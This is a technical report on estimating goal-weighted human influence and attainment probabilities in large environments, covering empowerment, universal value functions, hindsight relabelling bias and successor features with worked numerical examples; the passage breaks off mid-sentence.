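# Estimating attainable value for many goals in large environments

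## What is being estimated, and why can it not be calculated exactly?

A person's influence over their surroundings depends largely on what they could bring about if they wanted to. Someone with savings and a working phone can bring about many more outcomes than someone locked in a room. Goal-weighted influence expresses this as a number. To compute it, one lists the goals the person might hold, works out how well they would do in pursuing each, and combines the results, giving more weight to the more likely goals. The tools come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent should act over time to collect reward. The calculation takes a few lines of code in a small world but is impossible to complete in a large one, so researchers approximate the answer with learned functions.

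One reason to want the number is to monitor how much power people still have. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out that human control can erode through many small, individually unremarkable transfers to AI systems, and that avoiding this means tracking the power people have left. A related number can be used to limit a robot's side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from a robot's reward when its actions make states of the world harder to reach, which gives it a reason to go around a vase instead of breaking it. The penalty measures what the robot can reach, rather than what people can. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig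 and Potham (2025) propose human power as the objective of an AI assistant, which would then open up options for people without guessing which one they want.

### States, policies and value

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It has states, which are complete descriptions of the world at one moment, and actions, which the agent chooses among. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state onward. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

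The Bellman equation makes value computable without tracing whole futures, because the value of a state equals the reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the process is certain to end and never returns to an earlier state, backward induction can compute these values by starting from the final states and working backwards one step at a time.

A goal, in the simplest treatment, is a set of states. "The room is warm" is the set of all states in which the room is warm, whatever else is true in them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the attainment probability C(s,g) of goal g from state s by a cut-off version of the Bellman equation:

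- C(s,g) = 1 if s already belongs to the goal;
- C(s,g) = 0 if s is a final state outside the goal;
- otherwise C(s,g) = γ times the expected value of C at the next state.

Suppose a person wants a warm room and must first light a boiler. Lighting it works nine times in ten, and the person gets only one try. A lit boiler always warms the room at the next step, and γ is 0.95. The warm room has C = 1. The state with the lit boiler is one step away from it, so it has C = 0.95. The starting state has C = 0.95 × (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0), or about 0.81. With γ = 1 it would be 0.9, the probability of success.

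Some goals concern the path taken rather than the final state, such as never entering a certain room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that these goals are also sets of states if each state records the history that led to it. The same formula then applies, but the number of states grows enormously.

The expected value in the formula depends on what the person does, and researchers model this differently. Krakovna and colleagues assume the best possible policy. They define the reachability of state y from state x as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best policy takes to get from x to y. Heitzig and Potham model how a person with that goal would really act, including their habits and mistakes. Assuming the best policy counts a goal as attainable even if reaching it requires a control panel the person cannot read. A behavioural model avoids this, but its errors become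 errors in C.

### Adding up the goals

The last ingredient is the goal distribution p(g), the weights that say how likely each goal is. The obvious aggregate is the weighted mean of the attainment probabilities:

A(s) = Σ p(g) · C(s,g), summed over all goals g.

Its precedent is a measure that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) built in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to study AI systems rather than people. They treat every reward function as a possible goal and average the optimal value of a state over a distribution of reward functions. They then subtract the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control, and rescale by (1 − γ)/γ so that the result stays finite as γ approaches 1. In one of their examples, each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1. A dead end scores 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle permanently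 in either of two states scores 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. This ranking depends on the distribution. If all the weight is on a reward function that is positive only in the dead end, the dead end gets the top score, so choosing the distribution is a separate problem.

Heitzig and Potham aggregate differently. Their individual power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ, summed over all goals g, with ζ greater than 1.

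Power is measured in bits. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty, and no other goals, has log₂ k bits. The logarithm makes power add up across unrelated parts of life. If two situations do not interact, the chance of attaining a goal in both is the product of the two chances, so the sums over goals also multiply and their logarithms add.

Heitzig and Potham explain the exponent ζ (zeta) with two menus. On the first, a person chooses between two outcomes and gets the one they choose. On the second, the person chooses between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two outcomes, so each of four outcomes can be reached with probability 1/2. The first menu gives a sum of 2 × 1^ζ = 2. The second gives 4 × (1/2)^ζ, which is 2 if ζ = 1 but 1 if ζ = 2. With ζ = 2, the person therefore has one bit of power on the first menu and none on the second, but the weighted mean A(s),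 with four equally likely goals, is 0.5 for both.

That seems right for coin tosses, since a person who cannot count on getting what they choose has little to plan with. But the same exponent also makes I(s) rise when a person gets better at what they could already do and equally worse at what they struggled with, which is harder to like. If two goals have attainment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, and these change to 0.9 and 0.2, the sum of squares rises from 0.73 to 0.85 and I(s) goes up by about 0.22 bits. Heitzig and Potham adopt this property as an axiom, which they call reliability preference, and it is the axiom that forces ζ above 1.

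Their case for setting ζ to exactly 2 rests on symmetry. If a person fully controls which of k outcomes occurs, power is log₂ k. If chance alone picks the outcome, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ = 2. This argument relies more on tidiness than on anything known about people, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow any ζ from 1 upwards. A small ζ favours a wide range of goals, while a large ζ favours a few goals that the person can attain almost surely.

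The two aggregates also differ in how they weight goals. I(s) contains no p(g), so every goal in the list counts equally. In Heitzig and Potham's scheme, the assistant knows which goals are possible but holds no belief about which one the person has. They also suggest a middle way, which replaces the plain sum with an expected value over a distribution of goals.

### Counting distinctions instead of goals

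Empowerment, an older measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, leaves out goals. It is meant to capture how prepared an agent is, for any agent in any world. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

The mathematics comes from the theory of noisy communication, with a person's action as the message sent and the later state of the world as the message received. The entropy H of a variable, −Σ p log₂ p over its possible values, measures its uncertainty in bits. The mutual information between action A and later state S is H(S) − H(S|A), which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce, known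 in communication theory as the channel capacity. In a deterministic world, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach, so eight such states give three bits regardless of whether anyone could want them.

The two families of measures are related. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment has a lower bound that rises with individual power. But the measures can still rank situations very differently, as a small invented case shows.

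### Heating and wall colour

A person controls the heating and the colour of a wall through an unreliable app. The room can be warm or cold, and the wall can be blue or white. The person might have one of four goals: a warm room or a cold room, with weight 0.45 each, or a blue wall or a white wall, with weight 0.05 each. If the person has control over a variable, it takes the value they want with probability 0.9. Without control, it takes each value with probability 0.5. There is a single step and no discounting.

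When the person has both controls, C = 0.9 for every goal, so A(s) = 0.9. If the person loses the heating control, C drops to 0.5 for the two temperature goals and A(s) falls by 0.36, to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the person loses the wall colour control, A(s) falls by 0.04, to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

Empowerment is the same for the two losses. In each channel, the person can make both results equally likely, which gives one bit of uncertainty about the result. Once the action is known, the 10 per cent error rate leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits for both the heating and the wall.

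| | Both controls | Heating lost | Wall colour lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean A(s) | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Individual power I(s), ζ = 2 | 1.70 bits | 1.08 bits | 1.08 bits |
| Empowerment | 1.06 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

Individual power, in the middle row, measures goal attainment, but it also treats the heating and the wall colour alike because its sum gives the four goals equal weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest using an expected value instead of the sum, and the weights then separate the two variables. Losing the heating lowers the measure by 1.40 bits, while losing the wall colour lowers it by 0.10 bits.

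The importance of a variable is how much goal-weighted influence falls when the person loses control over that variable. In this example, it is 0.36 for the heating and 0.04 for the wall. This is this report's own working definition, but it is similar to the value-difference measures of Krakovna and colleagues, which compare two states by applying a summary function to the difference in each source of value and taking a weighted sum. If the sources are goals and the weights are p(g), the two approaches are nearly the same.

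The definition is awkward because a variable's importance depends on what it does after the person loses control of it. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for warm and 0.1 for cold, and the heating jams on warm. Then A(s) is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.89, so the importance is only 0.01 even though the person has lost all control over the temperature. With slightly more weight on warm, the importance would be negative. The weighted mean measures whether people get what they want, so a machine that always delivers the popular choice scores well. Krakovna and colleagues define relative reachability so that only losses count. Applying that rule to each goal here would give the jammed heating an importance of 0.09.

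The importances of individual variables also need not add up to their joint importance. If only combined goals have weight, such as a warm room with a blue wall, full control gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, losing control of either variable leaves 0.45, and losing control of both leaves 0.25. Each variable then has an importance of 0.36, but their joint importance is 0.56, which is less than the sum of 0.72.

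### The cost of an exact answer

This calculation took only a few multiplications because the world had four states. For a single goal, backward induction visits every state and considers each action there and every outcome that might follow. The result applies only to that goal, so Heitzig and Potham repeat the calculation for each person, each goal and each action of both the human and the robot. They offer the method only for small games in which the world never returns to an earlier state. They warn that if it can return, their equations may have more than one solution, so an exact answer may not be well defined. The attainment probabilities also depend on the assistant's policy, and changing it can alter any of them.

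The main obstacle is the number of states. Thirty on/off switches have 2^30 states, a little over a billion. There are far more goals than states, because any set of states can be a goal. The four-state world above has 16 such sets, and for the thirty switches the number of sets has more than 300 million digits. If goals are reward functions, there are uncountably many, and Turner and colleagues remark that computing an optimal policy for even one of them is already hard.

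If only single states count as goals, the table of C(s,g) has a row and a column for every state. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) object that the naive calculation of reachability-based penalties is therefore quadratic in the number of states. The grid puzzles used in earlier work on side effects had dozens of states, so a table of a few thousand entries would be enough. SafeLife, the game they used instead, is based on Conway's Game of Life and has billions of states. A table for one billion states would have 10^18 entries.

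Empowerment leaves out goals, but it is still hard to calculate exactly. Salge and colleagues describe a maze in which the agent has five actions at each step, so its empowerment over n steps involves 5^n sequences of actions, which is 3,125 for five steps and almost ten million for ten. When chance plays a part, one must also find the probability distribution over those sequences that carries the most information, using an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities repeatedly until the result converges. *Effective empowerment* avoids this search by taking the person's behaviour as given. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adopts it as a computationally tractable substitute, but calculating it still requires the true human policy, which nobody has, so the paper uses a pre-trained language model instead.

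The sum over goals disappears in one case, when the possible futures form a tree, every state is a goal, and the person heads for a distant state by heading for the next state on the way. Heitzig and Potham show that 2^I(s) then equals 1 plus the sum, over all next states s′, of (γp)^ζ · 2^I(s′), where p is the probability of getting to s′. A single backward pass gives the power of every state. The pass still has to visit every node of the tree, and a tree of possible futures usually has far more nodes than distinct states.

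Both aggregates are built from sums over goals, so they can be estimated from averages over randomly drawn goals instead of the full list. Attainment probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a hundred independent draws from p(g) give A(s) with a standard error of at most 0.05, however many goals there are. But C(s,g) must still be computed separately for each sampled goal, which in a world of a billion states means a hundred passes over all billion states.

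## Can one learned function hold the value of every goal?

Repeating the whole calculation for each goal wastes work, because similar goals have similar values. For example, the routes to the kitchen table and the kitchen door are mostly the same. A universal value function uses this similarity. It is a single learned function, V(s,g), that takes a state and a goal and returns the value of that goal in that state. After training, evaluating another goal in a given state takes one evaluation of the function instead of another pass over every state.

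### One value function per question

Before researchers put all goals into one function, they learned many functions side by side. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) treats each value function as the answer to a question about a robot's surroundings. A question has four parts: a policy, a reward to add up, a rule for when to stop adding, and a final reward for stopping. For the question "How long until I hit something if I drive forward?", the policy is to always drive forward, the reward is 1 per time step, the adding stops when the front proximity sensor passes a threshold, and the final reward is 0. Each question has its own small learner, called a demon.

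The robot can follow only one policy at a time, but all the demons learn from the same stream of experience. Each demon learns off-policy, using the moments when the robot happens to act as that demon's policy would. In one experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 time steps while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, and all eight came close to the best possible behaviour. When the robot followed a single demon's policy throughout, that demon needed about 25,000 steps. Learning all eight goals therefore took only about four times as much experience as learning one.

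The approach also scales to some extent. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, describe earlier work in which a mobile robot accurately learned thousands of value functions in real time, but only for one policy at a time. Estimating attainable value requires a different policy for each goal. A horde also can't estimate the value of a goal that has no demon, so a world of thirty switches would need about a billion demons even if each goal were a single state.

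### Making the goal an input

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the horde with one function that takes the goal as a second input. In their simplest case, a goal is a single state, and reaching it earns a reward of 1, after which no more reward is counted. As they point out, V(s,g) then estimates what the first section called the attainment probability, C(s,g).

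Their preferred design has two streams. One network turns the state into a short list of n numbers, φ(s), and another turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). These lists are embeddings. A simple function combines them, for instance the dot product:

V(s,g) = φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + … + φₙ(s)ψₙ(g).

The values form a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. If every column is a mixture of a few basic patterns, a few numbers per row and per column can reproduce the whole table, so one learned function might be able to hold every value. In a maze of four rooms, three patterns gave recognisable value maps. One seemed to separate the insides of rooms from the corners, and the other two seemed to encode which room a square was in. Schaul and colleagues split the table into these short lists of numbers, then trained the two networks to produce them. This was about ten times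 faster than fitting the values directly.

Usually nobody has a table of true values, so the function has to learn from experience by bootstrapping. Let Q(s,a,g) be the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing g as well as possible. After a step from s to s′, the update moves Q(s,a,g) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′,a′,g), with the maximum over the next actions a′,

or towards r alone if s′ is the goal. The target contains the function's own current estimate, hence the name. A single recorded step can update the value of any goal, including goals that nobody was pursuing at the time. Schaul and colleagues found this training prone to instability. To steady it, they replaced the dot product with γ raised to the distance between the two embeddings, which keeps every value between 0 and 1.

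Schaul and colleagues tested the function on goals it had not trained on, using a scale where random actions score 0 and optimal actions score 1. After training with a random half of the squares in a small room as goals, the function guided an agent usefully to the other half. After training on goals in three rooms of a maze, it scored only 0.24 on goals in the fourth. In the bootstrapping experiment, the function generalised well once training covered about a quarter of the state-goal pairs, but it never reached optimal behaviour.

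Another experiment used the game Ms. Pac-Man, with each pellet as a goal. A universal function built from 29 demons produced value maps for five unseen pellets that resembled, by eye, the maps a larger horde had learned directly. These results suggest that the function estimates values fairly well for goals that lie between familiar ones, but much less well in unfamiliar regions.

### Learning from failed attempts

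Bootstrapping cannot pass any value back until the agent has reached a goal at least once. With thirty switches, random flipping almost never produces one particular pattern, so nearly every attempt looks like the same failure. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) lets the agent learn from these failures by storing each attempt and replaying it as if the agent had been aiming for something it did reach.

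Take four switches, all off, written 0000, and the goal 1111. Each step that ends outside the goal earns −1 and a step that ends in the goal earns 0. The agent flips the first, third and fourth switches, runs out of time at 1011, and has earned nothing but −1. The relabelling then goes as follows:

1. Store the three steps with the original goal, 1111.
2. Take a state the agent reached later in the attempt, here 1011, and store the same three steps again with 1011 as the goal.
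3. Recalculate the rewards for the new goal. The last step now earns 0.
4. Update the function on both versions. Over repeated updates, the value of the last step passes back to the earlier ones.

With γ = 0.98, and counting the attempt as over on arrival, the values come out like this:

| Step | Reward, goal 1111 | Reward, goal 1011 | Value learned for goal 1011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 → 1000 | −1 | −1 | −1.98 |
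| 1000 → 1010 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1010 → 1011 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The relabelling is valid because the goal affects which switches the agent flips but not what a switch does. After enough such attempts, the function has been trained on many patterns as goals, and it can generalise to 1111 even though the agent has never reached it.

These values are sums of penalties, so they still need to be converted to attainment probabilities. Under the same assumptions, the conversion is C = γ(1 + (1 − γ)V). For the first step, this gives 0.98 × (1 − 0.02 × 1.98) = 0.94, which is 0.98³, the correct value for a goal three steps away.

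In Andrychowicz and colleagues' switch-flipping test, ordinary deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network by bootstrapping, could handle at most 13 switches. With relabelling it easily handled 50, which have more than 10^15 possible states. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The arm's learning algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling, but solved all three almost perfectly with it, provided the replayed goals came from later in the same attempt. Training on many goals was even faster than training on only the goal of interest.

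On a physical robot, the lifting policy at first failed in three of five trials because the camera's estimate of the box's position was slightly off. After retraining with artificial noise in the observations, it succeeded in all five.

### When relabelling rewards luck

Relabelling treats any action that led to a state as a good way to reach it. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove that hindsight replay is unbiased in deterministic worlds where every goal is reachable from every state. When actions have random outcomes, it can be badly biased. Their counterexample adds an action that moves the agent to a random state and keeps it there permanently. Wherever the agent lands, relabelling makes that state the goal and records the jump as a success. Blier and Ollivier prove that hindsight replay overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in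 their experiments the agent learned to choose it every time.

The heating example from the first section shows how this would affect an estimate of influence. Suppose a person who wants a warm room presses the "warm" button 100 times. The room becomes warm 90 times if the heating works, and 50 times by chance if the button is dead. Training replays each attempt once with its original goal and four more times with the outcome it reached as the goal. For the dead button, the records for "warm" therefore contain the 100 original attempts, 50 of them successful, plus 200 relabelled copies of the successes. The estimated chance of a warm room is 250/300, or 0.83, when the true chance is 0.5. For the working button, the estimate is 450/460, or 0.98, when the true chance is 0.9. Control over the heating raises the chance of a warm room by 0.4, but the estimates put the increase at only about 0.15.

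So the bias inflates all the values, especially where the person has least control, which is about the worst pattern of error for a measure of influence.

One correction, used by Blier and Ollivier, is to draw the goal at random, independently of what happened in the attempt. Each update raises the value of the goal that the current state satisfies, then passes value back from the next state for the randomly drawn goal. The method is unbiased, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample, and it failed to learn the robot pushing task that hindsight replay had solved.

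Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, keep the relabelling and reweight the records instead. They mix relabelled goals with goals chosen without regard to the outcome, which make up a share α of the records. A step from s to s′ under action a gets the weight

W = f(g|s,a) / (α f(g|s,a) + (1 − α) f(g|s′)),

where f is the probability that g would come up as a relabelled goal, judged before the outcome (from s and a) or after it (from s′). For the dead button, α is 1/3, f(g|s,a) is 0.5, and f(g|s′) is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. Successes get a weight of 0.6 and failures a weight of 3. The 250 successes then count as 150 and the 50 failures also count as 150, which brings the estimate back to 0.5. The awkward part is that the weights depend on how often each goal comes about, so the network has to learn that as well, at about 2.5 times the number of network evaluations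 per update.

In a simulated driving task, hindsight replay learned to run a red light, while the reweighted version learned to wait. When a robot threw a ball in uncertain wind, reweighting raised the success rate from 55 to 75 per cent. On a physical robot whose route was sometimes blocked, the reweighted version reached six of ten goals, compared with four of ten for hindsight replay. Schramm and colleagues' proof requires the state to contain everything relevant to what happens next. They also argue that an earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, wrongly assumes that the next state is independent of the relabelled goal.

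### Value as distance

Another way to constrain a universal function is to treat value as a distance. Let d(s,g) = log C(s,g) / log γ. In a deterministic world this is simply the number of steps from s to g. An agent with the best policy can always go to some intermediate state w first and continue to g from there, so C(s,g) is at least C(s,w) × C(w,g). If someone can attain the station with probability 0.9, and the airport from the station with probability 0.8, then they can attain the airport with probability at least 0.72. In terms of distance this is the triangle inequality:

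d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g).

Ordinary distances are symmetric, but attainability is not, since an agent can break a vase in one step and may be unable to mend it. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but doesn't have to be symmetric, and quasimetric methods restrict the learned function to this form. This restriction rules out many incorrect functions before training starts and can also reduce the number of update rounds. One-step bootstrapping needs about 1,024 rounds to carry a value back over 1,024 steps, while joining two paths of equal length doubles the distance covered each round and needs only ten.

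The inequality holds for the best policy, but it can fail for people. Someone who could reach the station, and could reach the airport from there, may never think of going by train. It can also fail when the intermediate goal is a set of states. "Being at a railway station" is easy to attain, but the nearest station may have no trains to the airport. In Heitzig and Potham's work, goals are sets of states and people act imperfectly, so a quasimetric could overstate what those people can attain.

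### Which goals still fail

Researchers usually test these methods on *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated tasks with 85 datasets across eight types of environment, covering locomotion, object manipulation and drawing. The learner gets a fixed collection of recorded behaviour without rewards and cannot try actions itself. This setup suits estimating human influence, since nobody can have people attempt thousands of goals at random.

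Many methods fail on long tasks. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares fourteen methods on a giant maze that a simulated humanoid must walk through. One-step bootstrapping reaches the goal in 3 per cent of trials. Bootstrapping over several steps at a time succeeds in 78 per cent, and using recorded outcomes instead of the learner's own estimates succeeds in 79 per cent. Presumably each one-step update adds a little error, and over a very long route the accumulated error outweighs the signal. Three methods based on the triangle inequality score 3, 79 and 93 per cent, so using the inequality does not guarantee success.

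Stitching is a different difficulty. In OGBench's stitching datasets, as *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes them, no single recording runs from the start to the goal. The learner has to join fragments of different journeys. *MSPR* (2026) gives average scores for such tasks, and a method's score there is a poor guide to its score in the giant maze:

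| Method | Giant humanoid maze | Stitching tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HIQL, which sets itself intermediate goals | 25% | 87% |
| Quasimetric RL | 3% | 52% |
| Contrastive RL, which learns to tell true futures from mismatched ones | 62% | 30% |

The two columns come from different experiments, so only comparisons within a column are safe. The 62 per cent is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42 points. When the agent works from camera images, HIQL's average on stitching tasks falls to 57 per cent.

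New combinations are hard in manipulation tasks too. *HDFlow* (2026) describes OGBench's cube, scene and puzzle tasks as tests of sequential and combinatorial generalisation, such as carrying out known moves in a new order. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) isolates the problem by training on recordings that each contain only one move, such as placing one cube or pressing one button, and then testing on tasks that need several. A policy that imitates recorded behaviour succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts when trained on ordinary recordings, but in only 13 per cent when trained on the single-move ones. Adding training goals from a learned model of future states raised the second figure to 52 per cent.

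Deeper networks also help. In 2025 Kevin Wang and colleagues trained goal-reaching networks with up to 1,024 layers, instead of the usual two to five, and reported that contrastive RL performed 2 to 50 times better, depending on the task.

When a learned function is used to estimate influence, a low value for a distant goal can mean either that the goal is out of reach or that the function failed to join the steps that lead there. In the giant maze, the best method shows that the goals are attainable, but a one-step learner's success rate would suggest that they are not. Saving for a house and changing careers both take many steps that few people have recorded from start to finish, so a learned function could easily undervalue these goals in the same way.

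### Reading influence off the function

Given a universal value function, goal-weighted influence is easy to calculate. Draw goals from p(g), evaluate V(s,g) for each, and take the average. With the dot-product design there is a shortcut, because the sum over goals can move inside the product:

A(s) = Σ p(g) φ(s)·ψ(g) = φ(s)·ψ̄, where ψ̄ = Σ p(g) ψ(g).

After calculating the average goal embedding ψ̄ once, one can find the influence available in any state with a single dot product. A similar method works for Heitzig and Potham's individual power with ζ = 2. The sum of squares equals φ(s)ᵀMφ(s), where M is the sum of ψ(g)ψ(g)ᵀ over all goals. With seven numbers per embedding, M has 49 entries, regardless of the number of goals.

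The bootstrapping rule takes the maximum over actions, so these values are for the best possible policy. Estimating the values for a person instead means replacing the maximum with an average over the actions the person would take when pursuing goal g, which requires a model of their behaviour for each goal.

The more serious difficulty is that measuring influence depends on the size of the values, while choosing an action only requires ranking the actions available in one state for one goal. If the function halves every value for the two temperature goals, the ranking stays the same and the agent behaves as before, but the measured importance of the heating drops from 0.36 to 0.18.

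Some methods rescale values in this way by design. Blier and Ollivier's method learns a density, which in a world with finitely many goals is the value of each goal divided by the probability of drawing that goal in training. They point out that the density ranks actions correctly for any one goal. But if the training goals come from p(g), averaging the densities with the same p(g) cancels the weights. In the heating example, the result is the plain sum of the four values, and losing either the heating or the wall colour lowers it by 0.8, so the heating no longer seems to matter more than the paint. Multiplying each density by the probability of its goal before averaging corrects this.

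The experiments also show that agents can behave well even when their value estimates are inaccurate. Schaul and colleagues found that behaviour became optimal with only a few numbers per embedding, while the errors in the values kept shrinking as they added more. Schramm and colleagues limit their correction weights to a fixed range to keep training stable. Their agents did best with a range of roughly 0.77 to 1.3, which leaves some of the bias in place. Correcting the estimate for the dead button takes weights of 0.6 and 3, so that range would give 0.75 instead of the correct 0.5.

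A benchmark of success rates cannot detect such errors, and some high-scoring policies have no value function. A direct test is to let the agent pursue many goals and compare its discounted rewards with the values the function predicted. Schramm and colleagues did this for a ball-throwing robot. Their method had the better success rate, but its predicted values were lower than the discounted rewards the robot earned. The same test on people would need records of what each person was trying to achieve and what happened.

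## How can the value of a new goal be read off without new training?

A universal value function has to estimate the value of any goal left out of its training, and its estimates were poor for goals in an unfamiliar part of a maze. Another family of methods learns only how much time a policy will spend in each state. The policy's value for a new goal is then the sum of that goal's rewards in each state, weighted by the time spent there.

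### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which is a table for one fixed policy. The entry M(s,s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ by someone who starts in s. A visit t steps away counts γ^t, and starting in a state counts as a visit to it. The table obeys its own version of the Bellman equation:

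M(s,s′) = (1 if s = s′, otherwise 0) + γ × the expected value of M(next state, s′).

The value of any reward function r is then V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′.

Suppose a person walks from the hall to the stairs, then to the attic, and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the table is easiest to fill in from the bottom. Someone in the attic makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to it. The stairs row is one visit to the stairs plus 0.9 times the attic row, and the hall row is one visit to the hall plus 0.9 times the stairs row.

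| Starting in | Visits to hall | Visits to stairs | Visits to attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Stairs | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Attic | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row adds up to 10, since the person is always in one of the three places. Suppose a reward function chosen after the table was filled in gives 2 in the hall, −1 on the stairs and 0.5 in the attic. Its value from the hall is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 8.1 = 5.15, and calculating it takes no further learning.

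These values count every step spent in the goal, but an attainment probability counts only the arrival. If the goal is a single state, dividing by M(goal, goal) corrects this. For example, M(hall, attic) / M(attic, attic) is 8.1/10 = 0.81, which is correct for a goal two steps away because 0.9² = 0.81. The division doesn't work for a goal with several states, because the number of later visits depends on which state the person enters first. Such a goal needs its own table, in which the walk ends when the person reaches the goal.

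### Features instead of states

A table with a row and a column for each of a billion states is as impractical here as it was for attainment probabilities. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, shrink it by counting features instead of states. A feature is a number that describes one step, such as 1 if the room is warm and 0 if not. If φ is the list of d features for a step, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

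r = φ·w = φ₁w₁ + … + φ_d w_d.

The weights w express what someone wants. For example, if a factory's production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change, each new price list is a new w.

The successor features ψ(s,a) are the expected discounted sum of φ after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. They obey the recursion

ψ(s,a) = expected value of [φ + γ ψ(s′,a′)],

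where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Since w is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum, and the value of the action is just Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w.

In the house with the unreliable heating app, four features would be enough: warm, cold, blue and white. If γ = 0.9 and some policy has ψ = (6, 4, 5, 5), the policy is worth 6 to a person who wants warmth, with w = (1, 0, 0, 0). To a person who also mildly dislikes white walls, with w = (1, 0, 0, −0.2), it is worth 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 5. ψ has four numbers however many other things the house contains. If every possible step had its own feature, ψ would become Dayan's table again, extended to include actions.

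Often nobody can write down the weights w, but example states with their rewards are available. One can then estimate w by linear regression of the rewards on the features, as *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes.

### Why one policy is not enough

It's tempting to compute goal-weighted influence directly from such a table. Take the successor representation of how people behave, evaluate every goal, and average. But the answer contains no information about choice. For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so the average over goals becomes the value of a single average reward:

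Σ_g p(g) V_g(s) = Σ_s′ M(s,s′) r̄(s′), where r̄ = Σ_g p(g) r_g.

Suppose a person at a junction is equally likely to want the left end or the right end, with one step and no discounting. The average reward is 0.5 at both ends, so the table gives 0.5 whether the person always goes left, tosses a coin, or has to go left because the right-hand door is locked. Only the person facing the locked door should score 0.5. A free person can go to whichever end they want and attain the goal every time, so they should score 1.

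The same thing happens in the heating example. Under a fixed policy, the chances of warm and cold add up to 1, as do the chances of blue and white. The average is therefore 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 whether or not the person controls anything, so the importance of both variables is zero.

With unequal weights the average is no longer constant, but it still measures the wrong thing, because it shows how well one habit serves the more heavily weighted goal. If 80 per cent of the weight is on the left end, a habit of going left scores 0.8 and a habit of going right scores 0.2. Squaring the attainment probabilities, as in individual power, doesn't help either. A free person with a habit of going left gets 1² + 0² = 1, or zero bits, the same as the person behind the locked door.

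To measure influence, one has to find the response to each goal first and average afterwards. For a person who responds as well as possible, the order of the two operations gives an inequality:

Σ_g p(g) max_π V_g^π(s) ≥ max_π Σ_g p(g) V_g^π(s).

On the left side, the person picks a policy π after learning their goal, while on the right they must commit to one policy beforehand. At the junction, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5, and the difference is the value of being able to choose. The policy they pick doesn't have to be optimal. The people in Heitzig and Potham's model make mistakes, but their actions still depend on their goals.

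This matters for data about people, which often pools many individuals. If half of a crowd goes left and half goes right, the successor representation is the same whether each person went where they wanted or a guard directed them at random.

### Choosing from a library of policies

The simplest way to make the response depend on the goal is to keep a library of policies, each with its own successor features. For a new w, the agent computes ψ_i(s,a)·w for every policy i in the library and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They prove that, with exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library. It can be better than all of them because it can follow one policy in some states and another in others.

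At the junction, a library with "go left" and "go right" gives a value of 1 for each goal, so the average is 1. If the right-hand door is locked, the values are 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5. The average is also lower if the library has only one policy, because there is no other policy to choose. With exact successor features, the highest value in the library cannot exceed the attainable value, because a policy in the library achieves it.

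Barreto and colleagues also limit how much the new policy can lose compared with the best possible one:

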